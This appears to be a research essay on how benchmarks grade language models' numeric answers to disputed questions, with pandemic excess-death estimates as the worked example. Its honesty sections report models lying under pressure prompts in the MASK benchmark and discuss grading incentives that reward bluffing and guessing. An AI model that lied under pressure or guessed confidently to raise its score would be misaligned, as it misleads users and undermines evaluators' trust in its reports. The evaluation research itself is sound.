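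People therefore have a good reason to give narrower ranges than a statistician would like, but it is less clear that the same reason justifies narrow ranges from a language model. A listener can usually tell when a friend is guessing, but a model's guess looks the same as its recall of a published figure. Yaniv and Foster note that speakers get credit for being informative immediately, but get credit for being accurate only when the truth comes out. Training on human ratings could reward a model in the same way if the raters don't check its figures.

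### Three faults that one score can merge

Calling a bare number "overconfident" is ambiguous because the word has three meanings, which Moore and Healy separate in *The Trouble With Overconfidence* (2008). *Overestimation* is overrating one's own performance, like a student who got three quiz questions right and believes it was five. *Overplacement* is overrating one's rank relative to others. *Overprecision* is being too sure that one's beliefs are accurate. When researchers ask for 90% confidence intervals, the intervals contain the right answer less than half the time.

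Overprecision can occur without overestimation or overplacement. If 100 students are each at least 90% sure that they scored below 5, and 20 of them scored above 5, they were too certain of a low score. A model can be too certain of a death toll that is too low, too high or about right. Moore and Healy criticize the most common kind of experiment, in which people report how sure they are that a particular answer is correct, because it can't separate overprecision from overestimation. A benchmark that collects only a model's percentage confidence in each answer has the same problem.

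Moore and Healy define overprecision as a property of beliefs, so "14.9 million" isn't necessarily overprecise in their sense. The model's estimate of the toll could range from 13 to 20 million, and the answer may report only a central value. The answer is overprecise in the broader sense that its wording is more exact than the evidence supports. To establish overprecision in the narrower sense, an evaluator has to ask the model for its uncertainty.

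For grading, it helps to distinguish three faults:

- *Distance*: every value in the answer is outside the credible range.
- *Too little stated uncertainty*: the answer leaves out values that the evidence supports.
- *Too much stated uncertainty*: the answer includes values that the evidence rules out.

The table shows the size of each fault in six answers about excess deaths in 2020 and 2021. The credible range runs from the bottom of the WHO interval to the top of the IHME interval, or 13.3 to 19.6 million.

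| Answer | Distance from the range (millions) | Share of the range left out | Width outside the range (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14.9 million | 0 | 100% | 0 |
| 16.8 million | 0 | 100% | 0 |
| 14 to 16 million | 0 | 68% | 0 |
| 13 to 20 million | 0 | 0% | 0.7 |
| 5 to 50 million | 0 | 0% | 38.7 |
| 5.4 million | 7.9 | 100% | 0 |

For "5.4 million", a careful grader would also record that the model had confused reported deaths with excess deaths.

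### Six answers under five rules

A single score has to combine these faults or ignore some of them. The next table shows the same answers graded by five of the rules described earlier. The containment column uses SimpleQA Verified's instructions, which don't cover ranges, but a range would probably be graded "not attempted" under them. The overlap column uses DeepWeb-Bench's general rule and assumes that the model explains how it got its range. The interval score is calculated at the 90% level and averaged over the two bodies' central figures, and lower is better. For E_n, the reference is the hull written as 16.45 ± 3.15 million, and the answer's uncertainty is half its width. An E_n between −1 and 1 passes, and the table omits the sign.

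| Answer | Containment | Overlap | Intersection divided by union | Interval score | E_n |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14.9 million | correct | 0 | 0 | 33 | 0.49 |
| 16.8 million | correct | 0 | 0 | 33 | 0.11 |
| 14 to 16 million | not attempted | 0.5 | 0.32 | 24 | 0.44 |
| 13 to 20 million | not attempted | 1 | 0.90 | 7 | 0.01 |
| 5 to 50 million | not attempted | 1 | 0.14 | 45 | 0.49 |
| 5.4 million | incorrect | 0 | 0 | 223 | 3.51 |

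The rules that give credit for ranges all favour "13 to 20 million", and no rule ranks "5.4 million" above any other answer. The rules rank the answers in between differently. The overlap rule gives "5 to 50 million" full marks and "14.9 million" none, the interval score ranks "14.9 million" higher, and E_n does not distinguish between them.

The reversal happens because the two rules treat width differently. The overlap rule does not penalize the 38.7 million of unsupported width in "5 to 50 million". The interval score gives the same answer a penalty of 45 for its width, whether WHO or IHME is right. "14.9 million" has no width, so its penalty is 0 if WHO is right and 66 if IHME is right, because it misses IHME's estimate by 3.3 million. Its average penalty is 33.

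But the interval score's ranking depends on the confidence level. At 95%, a miss adds 40 points per million instead of 20, so "14.9 million" scores 66 and "5 to 50 million" still scores 45. The two answers tie at about 92.7%. The ranking in the United Nations example reverses at almost the same level. "140 to 150" beats "50 to 300" at 90% confidence, with a score of 190 against 250, but loses at any level above 92.5%. An evaluator who picks 95% because it is the usual level in science therefore also ranks the bare number below an almost useless range.

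The overlap rule has a different weakness here. It gives the same mark to "14.9 million", which is WHO's headline estimate, and "5.4 million", which is wrong by at least 7.9 million. If a benchmark reports only this score, a developer can't tell whether a model has learned the wrong facts or states the right ones too exactly.

The answer "16.8 million" passes the containment rule even though neither body's interval includes it, because the hull also covers the gap between the two intervals. In an equal-weight pool of the two estimates, values near 16.8 million are only about a fifth as likely as values near 14.9 million.

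Accepting the number can still be reasonable, but the grader can't tell whether the model averaged two published figures or made one up. The interval score doesn't separate these cases either, because any single number from 14.9 to 18.2 million misses the two central figures by 1.65 million on average. If the evaluator averages over both bodies' full distributions instead, "16.8 million" does better than "14.9 million" (33 against about 40), even though neither body supports it.

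### Rounding, "about" and the wording of the question

A number without a range can still imply a level of precision. One convention, similar to the original SimpleQA's rule for numbers, is to treat the last digit as indicating that precision. This gives a single number an implied width, so we can divide its error by its width, as Yaniv and Foster suggest doing for estimates. If IHME's central figure is right, "14.9 million" is off by 33 times its implied width of 0.1 million, and "15 million" is off by 3.2 times its implied width of 1 million. The rounder number is slightly further from WHO's estimate but implies much less precision.

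However, rounding is too crude to express the whole range. The hull is 6.3 million wide, so the convention would be to round to the nearest ten million, which turns WHO's 14.9 million into "10 million" and IHME's 18.2 million into "20 million". Both are outside the hull, so a containment rule would mark them wrong. A benchmark designed to encourage rounding should check whether the implied range (15 to 25 million for "20 million") overlaps the credible range. Many readers also don't follow the convention, and some would take "20 million" literally.

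Adding "about" is easier, and "about 15 million" seems a reasonable short answer to a casual question. It shows that the number is an estimate, but not whether the error might be half a million or five million. A model could also add "about" to every number it gives, and the word would then carry no information. Evaluators can check for this by comparing how often the model hedges on quantities with different uncertainties. WHO estimates Russia's excess deaths to within about 3%, so a model that hedges as often on that figure as on India's less certain one isn't using "about" to describe the evidence.

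What the prompt asked for also affects whether a bare number is an error. Epoch AI requests a "single best guess", so a model that gives a range has ignored the instruction. DeepWeb-Bench warns about precision, and a model that gives a needlessly exact number has ignored that warning. A plain question such as "How many people died because of the pandemic?" doesn't make clear what kind of answer is appropriate.

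People's answers also depend on the options they have. Ackerman and Goldsmith (2008) let participants choose how coarse their answers would be. When participants knew little, they often gave an answer they weren't confident in because a safer one would have been uninformative. But when they could say "don't know", they could avoid choosing between a doubtful answer and an uninformative one. A benchmark that penalizes abstention may therefore cause some of the needlessly exact answers it counts as faults.

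An evaluator can separate style from overprecision by asking the same question twice, first plainly and then, in a new conversation, with a request for a 90% interval. If the model answers "14.9 million" and then "13 to 20 million", it gave a single number the first time as a matter of style. If its interval is "14.8 to 15.0 million", it is overprecise even when the prompt asks for a range. Both models would get the same grade on the plain question, but developers could fix the first by changing how it phrases answers, while they would have to improve the second model's estimates of its own uncertainty.

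### Separating omission from contradiction

GAMUT, a benchmark that Meta released in August 2026, grades leaving something out more leniently than getting it wrong. Chen, Feizollahi and colleagues (2026), in *Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation*, built it to test whether long answers are complete. The questions are about photographs, most of them taken with smart glasses, and one asks what the ingredients of a rice dish are and how to prepare it. A judge model compares each answer with about 15 separate checks and gives each check one of four verdicts: "meets", "partially meets", "missing" or "contradicts". If M, P, S and C are the numbers of each verdict, the score for a group of equally important checks is

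s = (M + 0.5P − 2C) / (M + P + S + 2C).

An omission scores zero, while a contradiction loses two points and counts as two checks in the denominator. The team wanted a cautious answer to rank above a confident wrong one.

The penalty visibly affects the results. GPT-4o scored slightly higher overall than Qwen3-VL 235B, at 34.2% against 33.0%, even though it met only 29.7% of the checks and Qwen met 39.4%. Qwen contradicted 8.7% of the checks, compared with 3.4% for GPT-4o. If contradictions had counted the same as omissions, Qwen would have been about 9 points ahead, based on a rough calculation from the overall shares of each verdict.

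The judge's instructions give the example of a check that requires an engine displacement of 269 cubic inches. Answers of "268.5" and "around 270" meet the check, "between 250 and 300" only partially meets it because it is too vague to be useful, and "340" contradicts it. So the judge penalizes an answer heavily for being far from the required value and lightly for being vague, but doesn't penalize it for giving a single number without a range or qualifier.

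That standard is sensible for an engine, whose displacement the manufacturer knows exactly. It would probably be unfair if a check required WHO's estimate of "14.9 million excess deaths". The answer "340" is 26% above the engine's required value, and IHME's estimate of 18.2 million is 22% above WHO's, so the judge might well call IHME's estimate a contradiction. The width of "between 250 and 300" is 19% of the engine's required value, and the width of WHO's interval is 22% of its central estimate, so a model that quoted the interval without the central estimate might get only half credit. To be fair, the check would have to include the credible range.

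Chen and colleagues' method can also be adapted to grade the number and the uncertainty separately. Suppose that one check requires a figure consistent with 13.3 to 19.6 million, and another requires the answer to say that the toll is uncertain or disputed. With equal weights, the formula gives these scores:

| Answer | Figure | Uncertainty | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "WHO estimates 14.9 million and IHME 18.2 million" | meets | meets | 1.00 |
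| "5 to 50 million" | partially meets | meets | 0.75 |
| "14.9 million" | meets | missing | 0.50 |
| "I don't know" | missing | missing | 0 |
| "Exactly 14.9 million, and nobody disputes it" | meets | contradicts | −0.33 |
| "5.4 million" | contradicts | missing | −0.67 |

This seems closer to what both sides of the dispute want. A bare "14.9 million" gets credit for the number but loses some for omitting the uncertainty. "Exactly 14.9 million, and nobody disputes it" makes a false claim about the evidence and is scored as doing so. Neither the containment rule nor the interval score can distinguish these answers, because both use only the numbers.

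The scheme isn't perfect, since "5 to 50 million" still scores higher than "14.9 million". With GAMUT's tiers of importance, the two answers would score about the same, roughly 0.67, if the figure were in the top tier and the uncertainty in the next. The evaluator still has to decide how much each fault matters, but anyone who would weigh the faults differently can use the separate verdicts.

### Which answers lead to better decisions?

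The best way to choose those weights would be to find out how people use the answers. Suppose a government prepares for the next pandemic in proportion to its estimate of the last one's toll. Each million by which it underestimates that toll does 2 units of harm, and each million by which it overestimates does 1. Suppose also that the true toll is equally likely to be 14.9 or 18.2 million. The government plans for any single number it is given, but if it is given a range, it plans for the value two-thirds of the way up, which minimizes the expected harm if every value in the range is equally likely.

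| Answer | Toll planned for (millions) | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| 13 to 20 million | 17.7 | 1.9 |
| 16.8 million | 16.8 | 2.4 |
| 14 to 16 million | 15.3 | 3.1 |
| 14.9 million | 14.9 | 3.3 |
| 5 to 50 million | 35.0 | 18.5 |
| 5.4 million | 5.4 | 22.3 |

In this example, answering "14.9 million" leads to 1.7 times the loss from a good range, but far less than the loss from a very vague one. If overestimating were the worse mistake, the government would plan for a value one-third of the way up a range, and "14.9 million" would do slightly better than "13 to 20 million", with a loss of 1.65 against 1.87. So a bare number can be harmful or harmless, depending on which mistakes are worse. A chatbot often has no information about the decision the user faces, which is an argument for giving the range.

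That argument works only if people use ranges well, and the evidence on this is mixed. The strongest support comes from research on weather forecasts. *Communicating Probability Information in Weather Forecasts*, a review of the research, concludes that information about probability generally improves decisions if forecasters present it appropriately. In three experiments in *The Advantages of Predictive Interval Forecasts for Non‐Expert Users*, people who saw a temperature range with a stated probability were more decisive and better at spotting unreliable forecasts than people who saw one number. *Probabilistic Interval Forecasts* (Grounds, Joslyn and Otsuka, 2017) reports that the advantage extends beyond college students to a wide group of users.

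Goodwin, Önkal and Thomson (2010) found no such benefit in an experiment on factory production, reported in *Do forecasts expressed as prediction intervals improve production planning decisions?* Participants saw a single forecast, a 50% interval or a 95% interval, then decided how much of a product to make for the following week. Making too little cost twice as much per unit as making too much, or the reverse. The intervals did not improve participants' decisions, and made them less likely to adjust properly for the costlier mistake. This is direct evidence against the assumption in the table that planners know where in a range to aim. However, Goodwin and colleagues calculated that applying a simple rule of thumb to 85% intervals would lead to nearly optimal decisions, so intervals may need to come with advice on how to use them.

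A range may also fail to convey uncertainty. In *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, people read statistics about the present with a numerical statement of uncertainty, a verbal one or none. They rated the statistics about as uncertain with the numerical statement (3.70) as with none (3.72), and more uncertain with the verbal one (4.54). If the same holds for death tolls, readers would find "14.9 million (13.3 to 16.6 million)" no less certain than "14.9 million", and a sentence explaining that many countries never counted their dead might convey more uncertainty than the range does.

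Margins of error can even confuse people about the quality of the evidence. *Alternative Presentations of Overall and Statistical Uncertainty for Adults’ Understanding* describes randomized trials in which adults read about the effects of a public health measure involving glasses. Adding a margin of error helped only a minority interpret the statistical uncertainty, and it made participants think the overall evidence was less certain than it was. Describing the overall uncertainty in plain language worked better than not mentioning it, but most participants still misjudged how certain the evidence was.

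The best evidence suggests that users are more likely to follow a model's answer when the model admits uncertainty, contrary to what developers might fear. In *Are People More or Less Likely to Follow Advice*, Gaertig and Simmons (2023) ran 12 studies with 17,615 participants, who earned money for accurate predictions. Most of the studies were about sports, and one was about future COVID-19 deaths. Participants made a prediction and then saw a forecast, either alone ("45 total points") or with an interval ("a 75% chance" of 30 to 60 points). In 11 of the 12 studies, they followed the forecast more when it had an interval, though the difference was not always statistically significant.

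But the effect did not depend on whether the advice was good or bad, so an interval may also make people more likely to follow a poor estimate. This is a reason to grade the accuracy of a model's range, not just whether it gives one.

When a quantity is disputed, there is also the question of whether to give one combined range or each body's estimate. Sarma, Hedayati and Kay (2025), in *More Forecasts, More (Decision) Problems*, tested a similar choice with charts. Participants had a budget for protecting alpacas from freezing nights. Sending blankets cost $1,000, and failing to send them before a freeze cost $5,000, so the best policy was to send them whenever the chance of a freeze was at least 20%. Some participants saw several forecasts drawn as separate curves, and others saw only the outer bounds of all the forecasts, much like a combined range.

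When the forecasts were evenly spread, both groups gave more weight to the worst case. When most of the separate curves were close together, participants tended to discount the outlier. Similarly, a model that lists IHME's estimate of 18.2 million excess deaths, *The Economist*'s 18.0 million and WHO's 14.9 million may lead users to dismiss WHO's, although the two similar estimates may share the same fault. Giving only the combined range avoids this, but users can't see which estimate came from which source.

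Few experiments bear directly on answers from language models. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) compared ways of displaying a model's confidence to users. Showing it for each token (a word or part of a word) made users agree with the model more. Showing it for the whole answer, or for the relations between claims, did not increase agreement but made users less confident in their own answers. The form of a hedge therefore matters, but the study did not compare a single number with a range, and a few searches turned up no study that did. Evidence on disagreement between experts is also thin. *Theories of Uncertainty Communication*, by Lammers, Ferrari and colleagues, reviewed 413 experiments and found that few deal with deep uncertainty, where no agreed probabilities exist. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) notes that research on calibrated intervals has mostly put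 guaranteed coverage ahead of properties that decision makers may care about more, such as smaller losses.

Researchers could test the question fairly cheaply with once-disputed quantities that a better count later settled, as in the proposed test of the combining rules. Each participant would get one of four answers to the same question: a bare number, the number with "about", a combined range, or each body's estimate with a sentence on why the estimates differ. Participants would then make a decision with real money at stake, and the researchers would compare their losses, calculated from the later count. They would need to vary which mistake costs more, because a bare number that happens to err in the less costly direction will look better than it is.

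If the bare number led to larger losses than the alternatives, benchmarks would have good grounds to mark it down, and the size of the difference would indicate by how much. Otherwise, they could treat exactness as a matter of style.

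## What the scores show about honesty

Suppose a model believes that the pandemic killed between 13 and 20 million people but answers "14.8 to 15.0 million". It is being dishonest about how much it knows. A second model gives the same answer because it believes the range is that narrow, so it is honest but overprecise. Any rule that compares only the answer with the reference must give both models the same score.

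A poor score on a disputed quantity is weak evidence of dishonesty unless the evaluator also knows what the model believes. An answer that matches the model's belief is honest, even if the belief is wrong and the answer is therefore inaccurate. Calibration can only be measured over many questions. The table shows the four combinations of honesty and accuracy, treating WHO's estimate of 14.9 million as the truth.

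| Belief (millions) | Answer (millions) | Honest | Contains the truth | As uncertain as the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 to 20 | 13 to 20 | yes | yes | yes |
| 14.8 to 15.0 | 14.8 to 15.0 | yes | yes | no |
| 13 to 20 | 14.8 to 15.0 | no | yes | no |
| 17.1 to 19.6 | 17.1 to 19.6 | yes | no | no |

The model in the last row, which may have seen only IHME's estimate, gives the worst answer in the table and is perfectly honest.

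Proper scoring rules reward honest reporting, but they don't solve this problem, because a model that overstates its certainty can easily outscore an honest one that is less knowledgeable. In the third view's example, a model with a standard deviation of 1 million would have an expected interval score of 5.3 if it overstated its certainty by answering "14 to 16 million". An honest, well-calibrated model with a standard deviation of 2 million would average about 8.3, which is worse.

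### Five explanations of an exact answer

If a model answers a plain question about excess deaths with "14.9 million", there are at least five possible explanations:

- It knows only one estimate. ElephantBench's partial recall results suggest that this is common when the other account is rare online.
- It knows several estimates but reports one.
- It is badly calibrated, so it knows that estimates differ but is too sure which is right.
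- It is following the format that the prompt asks for or seems to expect.
- Its developer trained it on grading that rewards a single number.

A model that knows several estimates might report only one because of the expected format, its past training, or a wish to mislead the user. These explanations overlap, but most people would call only the last one dishonest.

Models almost stopped declining questions when Epoch AI began asking for a single best guess. The models presumably had the same information as before, so most of the earlier refusals depended on the instructions.

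### MASK: comparing statements with beliefs

To test for dishonesty, an evaluator has to find out what a model believes and then give it a reason to say something else. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) did this with 1,500 examples in *The MASK Benchmark*. They argue that many supposed tests of honesty measure accuracy, so models seem to become more honest when they have only learned more facts.

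Each example is about a proposition with a known answer, such as the US poverty rate in 2020, which was 11.4%. The test has three steps:

1. The researchers send a *pressure prompt*, which gives the model a reason to state a falsehood. Some of these prompts encourage it to invent or manipulate statistics.
2. In separate conversations, they ask about the same proposition three times in neutral terms. For yes-or-no propositions, they add two indirect questions. If the answers are consistent, they count as the model's belief. Otherwise, the model has "no belief".
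3. A judge model extracts the value in each reply, and a program compares the statement made under pressure, S, with the belief, B. If S ≠ B, the model lied.

Comparing B with the correct answer gives a separate accuracy score. The researchers record evasive replies and missing beliefs separately and count neither as a lie. The table shows four of the models, all now superseded.

| Model | Honest | Lied | Evasive or no belief | Accuracy |
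|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 47.6% | 26.6% | 25.8% | 82.2% |
| GPT-4o | 21.8% | 44.5% | 33.7% | 78.6% |
| Grok 2 | 14.2% | 63.0% | 22.8% | 72.5% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 13.9% | 13.1% | 73.0% | 23.0% |

Models that know more are not necessarily more honest. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but to have lower honesty scores (−0.60). Part of the negative correlation arises because small models often have no consistent belief to contradict. When Ren and colleagues left out those cases, the correlation weakened but did not disappear.

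MASK's headline honesty score is 100% minus the share of lies, so a model can also raise its score by saying nothing. Llama 3.2 1B scores 86.9% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 73.4%. But among cases where the model had a belief and made a clear statement, Llama lied in 49% and Claude in 36%.

The measurements seem reasonably reliable. Hand labels for 150 examples led to the same verdict as the automated process 86.4% of the time. The researchers also asked GPT-4o afterwards, without the pressure, whether it had lied, and its answers matched their verdicts in 83.6% of cases.

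### Can MASK handle beliefs that are ranges?

Ren and colleagues excluded widely debated facts from MASK, so it has no questions like the one about excess deaths. They also count only false statements as lies, not omissions. A model that knows both WHO's and IHME's estimates and answers "14.9 million" has at most left something out. If the model gives both estimates under pressure, its reply might even count as evasive, because the judge treats phrases such as "some people say" as taking no position.

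An evaluator could extend the method to ranges, but would have to change the consistency check. A model that is honestly unsure might answer "14.9 million", "16 million" and "18.2 million" in three neutral conversations. MASK would probably classify the model as having no belief, so nothing it said under pressure could count as a lie. But for a disputed quantity, the spread of answers is part of the belief. The evaluator could ask for a 90% interval in each conversation, or ask for a number many times and use the spread.

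The test S ≠ B also needs a replacement, since two honest intervals will rarely match exactly. Suppose the model's neutral 90% intervals are all close to 13 to 20 million. A reasonable set of verdicts on what it says under pressure would be:

| Statement under pressure | Verdict |
|---|---|
| "14.9 million" | consistent with the belief, but omits the uncertainty |
| "A 90% chance of 14.8 to 15.0 million" | understates the uncertainty |
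| "Exactly 14.9 million, and nobody disputes it" | contradicts the belief |
| "5.4 million excess deaths" | contradicts the belief |

To show an effect of pressure, the difference between the neutral and pressured intervals has to be larger than the ordinary variation between conversations. If the neutral intervals are 5 to 8 million wide, a pressured interval 5 million wide could be ordinary variation, but one 0.2 million wide is hard to explain by chance.

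A model's stated interval may not reveal what it believes. On FermiEval, GPT-4o-mini's internal probabilities gave better coverage than its stated intervals. Nothing in that test pushed the model to lie, so it is probably bad at putting its uncertainty into words. Evaluators should therefore compare intervals stated with and without pressure, because comparing stated intervals with internal probabilities could lead them to mistake poor self-knowledge for a lie.

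### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that models keep bluffing because most benchmarks reward it. If a correct answer earns 1 point and everything else earns 0, a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know". The researchers checked ten popular benchmarks and found that nine grade answers only as right or wrong.

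The same incentive favors exact answers. Kalai and colleagues note that bluffs are often specific, such as "September 30" where "sometime in autumn" would be safer. A student or model that gives the vaguer answer usually gets no credit.

They propose stating a confidence threshold t in the prompt and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. If the model's chance of being right is p, the expected score for answering is

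p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t),

which is above zero only if p is greater than t. The penalty is 1 point for a threshold of 50%, 3 points for 75% and 9 points for 90%. (The paper gives 2 points for 75%, but this must be a slip.)

Suppose a benchmark asks for the pandemic's excess deaths and accepts answers within 5% of a stored number. A model thinks there is a 45% chance that the stored number is WHO's, a 35% chance that it is IHME's and a 20% chance that it is something else. Its expected scores are:

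| Answer | No penalty | Penalty of 1 | Penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "14.9 million" | 0.45 | −0.10 | −1.20 |
| "18.2 million" | 0.35 | −0.30 | −1.60 |
| "WHO estimates 14.9 million and IHME 18.2 million" | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "I don't know" | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Without a penalty, the model should answer "14.9 million". That answer is also a guess about which body the benchmark's authors trust, which is a different question from how many people died. The penalty removes the incentive to guess but doesn't reward reporting both estimates, which still scores 0. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that sorting answers into correct, incorrect and "I don't know" is a "false trichotomy" that ignores degrees of uncertainty.

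The calculation shows what a score-maximizing model would do, but it doesn't show that this incentive shaped any particular model. The strongest evidence that such an incentive could shape a model comes from experiments that change the reward. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) describes a training method that gives a model 1 point for a correct answer or an explicit statement of uncertainty, and 0 for a wrong answer. Qwen3-8B rarely abstained before this training. Afterwards, it abstained on 55.2% of the questions in a test of factual recall, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from 22.3% to 40.2%. On a set of difficult science questions, it abstained on 27.5%, and its accuracy on those it answered rose from 49.4% to 60.9%.

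How often a model expresses uncertainty depends heavily on what its training rewards. The reward in this experiment is extreme, since a model could get full marks by never answering a question. It also doesn't teach the model to give a range.

Human raters can create a similar incentive. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) points out that annotators often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, and that reward models trained on their ratings learn the same preference. A developer could therefore stop optimizing for right-or-wrong benchmarks and still end up with a model that tends to give exact numbers.

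Models also give some falsely exact answers before this training. Kalai and colleagues show that a model trained only to imitate text will make errors on facts that have no pattern, such as birthdays. If 20% of the birthdays in its training data appear only once, they expect it to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. A model that invents a number therefore didn't necessarily learn to do so from grading, though grading may explain why later training didn't remove the habit.

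### AA-Omniscience: a penalty for wrong answers

AA-Omniscience, the benchmark from Artificial Analysis, follows part of this advice. Its main score is

index = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a),

where c is the number of correct answers, p partially correct, i incorrect and a not attempted. The index runs from −100 to 100. Because a wrong answer costs as much as a correct one earns, answering is worthwhile only if the model is more than 50% sure.

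Jackson and colleagues also report a *hallucination rate*, i / (p + i + a), which is the share of wrong answers among questions the model did not get fully right. The table shows results from the benchmark's launch in November 2025, all for models that their developers have since replaced. Values marked "about" are calculated from the other published figures.

| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Index |
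|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | about 49% | 4.8 |
| Grok 4 | 39% | 64% | about 0 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 26% | about −6 |
| GPT-5 (high) | 39% | 81% | about −10 |

GPT-5 answered more than twice as many questions correctly as Claude 4.5 Haiku but had a lower index because it guessed much more often. Only three of the 36 models scored above zero, so a model that declined every question would have scored zero and come fourth. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and suggest that a later version could halve the penalty for wrong answers. In practice, every model tested attempted at least 42% of the questions.

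A high hallucination rate shows that a model often answers when it shouldn't, which is useful to know before relying on it. But the rate doesn't distinguish sincere mistakes from bluffs. For example, a model that had learned only IHME's estimate would be counted as hallucinating if the benchmark stored WHO's.

The prompt makes it even harder to draw conclusions about honesty. It asks for just the answer, without an explanation, so a model that replies "14.9 million" and adds a sentence about IHME has arguably broken the instructions. The prompt also states that admitting ignorance is better than being wrong, but it doesn't specify how large the penalty for a wrong answer is. One model might answer only when its confidence is at least 90% and another whenever it is at least 50%, and both policies would be reasonable given the prompt.

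### Reading the SimpleQA Verified results

Haas and colleagues' 2025 results for SimpleQA Verified show how easily someone could mistake a difference in behavior for a difference in knowledge or honesty. These results also come from past models. The share of wrong answers is calculated from the other columns.

| Model | Accuracy | Accuracy on attempted questions | Not attempted | Wrong | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
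| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55.3% | 55.9% | 1.1% | 43.6% | 55.6 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 19.2% | 54.1% | 64.5% | 16.3% | 28.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27.8% | 28.7% | 3.1% | 69.1% | 28.2 |

Accuracy measures how often a user who asked one of these questions would have got the right answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy was nearly three times that of Claude Opus 4. Opus 4 may have been able to answer many of the questions it declined, so the scores don't show that Gemini had three times as much knowledge. If Opus 4 had answered every question, its accuracy could have been anywhere from 19.2% to 83.7%. It would probably have been below 54%, assuming that Opus 4 declined the questions on which it had less confidence.

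Accuracy on attempted questions measures how far a user can trust the answers a model gives. The two models were almost equal on this measure, but Gemini 2.5 Pro attempted nearly all the questions, while Opus 4 attempted about a third. Despite being this selective, Opus 4 was wrong on nearly half the questions it answered.

The share of questions not attempted measures how often the model avoided committing to an answer. Opus 4's 64.5% may reflect honesty about the limits of its knowledge, but it could also result from training to decline obscure questions whether or not the model knew the answer. Either way, it shows that right-or-wrong leaderboards don't force every developer to produce a model that guesses.

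The published table doesn't show how many of Opus 4's roughly 645 "not attempted" answers were sound ranges, because that grade also covers lists of candidates and some approximations. Sound ranges can't have been the majority, since only about 200 of the benchmark's questions ask for a number other than a date. A researcher with the replies could count them in an afternoon by regrading the answers to numeric questions.

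The judge's instructions do take account of admitted gaps in one case. If the question asks for the names of Barack Obama's children, "Malia" is incorrect, but a reply that gives Malia's name and admits to being unsure of the other counts as not attempted. With a similar distinction for disputed quantities, the judge would grade "WHO estimates 14.9 million, but I don't know of other estimates" less harshly than a bare number that didn't match the reference answer.

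F1 hides the differences in behavior almost completely. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash have nearly the same score, although Flash gave more than four times as many wrong answers. Adding a penalty separates them, and a large enough penalty also changes which model is best:

| Model | Correct minus wrong | Correct minus three times wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 11.7 | −75.5 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 2.9 | −29.7 |
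| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −41.3 | −179.5 |

Opus 4 overtakes Gemini 2.5 Pro once the penalty for a wrong answer exceeds about 1.3 points. The prompt didn't state any of these penalties, so the table shows which behavior would suit a user who minds errors that much, but not what the models would have done if the prompt had stated the penalty.

### What developers ask their models to do

The Model Spec is OpenAI's public description of how it wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* introduced the October 2026 version, which is organized around five values, including honesty and transparency. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarizes this value as being truthful about what the model "knows, does and is uncertain about".

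This standard depends on what the model itself knows and how uncertain it is. A model meets the standard if it sincerely repeats the only estimate it knows, but not if it denies a dispute it knows about. A benchmark that compares answers only with WHO's figure therefore can't test whether a model meets the standard.

The standard is harder to apply when a model that has learned both estimates answers only "14.9 million". The answer is not false, but it leaves out something the model is uncertain about. Newsroom America describes human agency, another of the five values, as strengthening people's ability to understand and choose for themselves, which favors mentioning the range. The superseded version (OpenAI, 2025) also listed expressing uncertainty as one way to reduce the harm from a model's errors.

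Users can still ask for a single number. The Spec's chain of command determines which instructions take priority, and the 2025 version let users override many defaults. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, considers this hierarchy fundamentally unchanged. If a user asks for one figure to put in a spreadsheet, a model that supplies it is following a reasonable request.

Mowshowitz contrasts the Spec's rules of action with Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, which emphasizes character and virtue. An evaluator can check a rule one answer at a time, but has to infer character from behavior in many situations. A stricter version of MASK comes closer to measuring character by running each pressure prompt ten times and counting the model as lying if it lies even once. Under this version, the share of prompts on which Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied rose from 26.6% to 42.1%,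 and GPT-4o's share rose from 44.5% to 63.0%.

OpenAI also tests how well its models follow the Spec, whose defaults cover honesty and factuality, using evaluations that Guo and Wolfe (2026) introduced in March. Questions about disputed quantities would be a useful addition, provided that the evaluators first find out what information the model has about them.

### A test that would separate the explanations

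Researchers could distinguish most of the five explanations by extending the previous section's pair of questions, again with a new conversation each time:

1. Ask the plain question, such as "How many excess deaths were there in 2020 and 2021?"
2. Ask for a 90% interval.
3. Ask which organizations have published estimates, and what they are.
4. Repeat the plain question with different formats. One version asks for a single number, and another says that a range or several estimates would be welcome.
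5. Repeat it with different stakes. Some prompts state a penalty for wrong answers, and others give the model a reason to mislead, as in MASK.

Repeating each step perhaps 20 times would help to distinguish recall from guessing. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday three times, it gave three different wrong dates, even though the prompt told it to answer only if it knew. A model that answers "14.9 million" 20 times out of 20 has probably learned the figure.

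Each explanation predicts a different pattern:

| Explanation | Asked for an interval | Asked for sources | Told that a range is welcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows one estimate | close to that body's interval | names one body | gives that body's range, if any |
| Badly calibrated | too narrow, even for other quantities | may name both bodies | gives a narrow range |
| Follows the format | wide | names both | gives a wide range |
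| Habit from training | wide | names both | often still gives one number |
| Misleads when it has a reason to | wide, but narrow under pressure | names both, but fewer under pressure | depends on the incentive |

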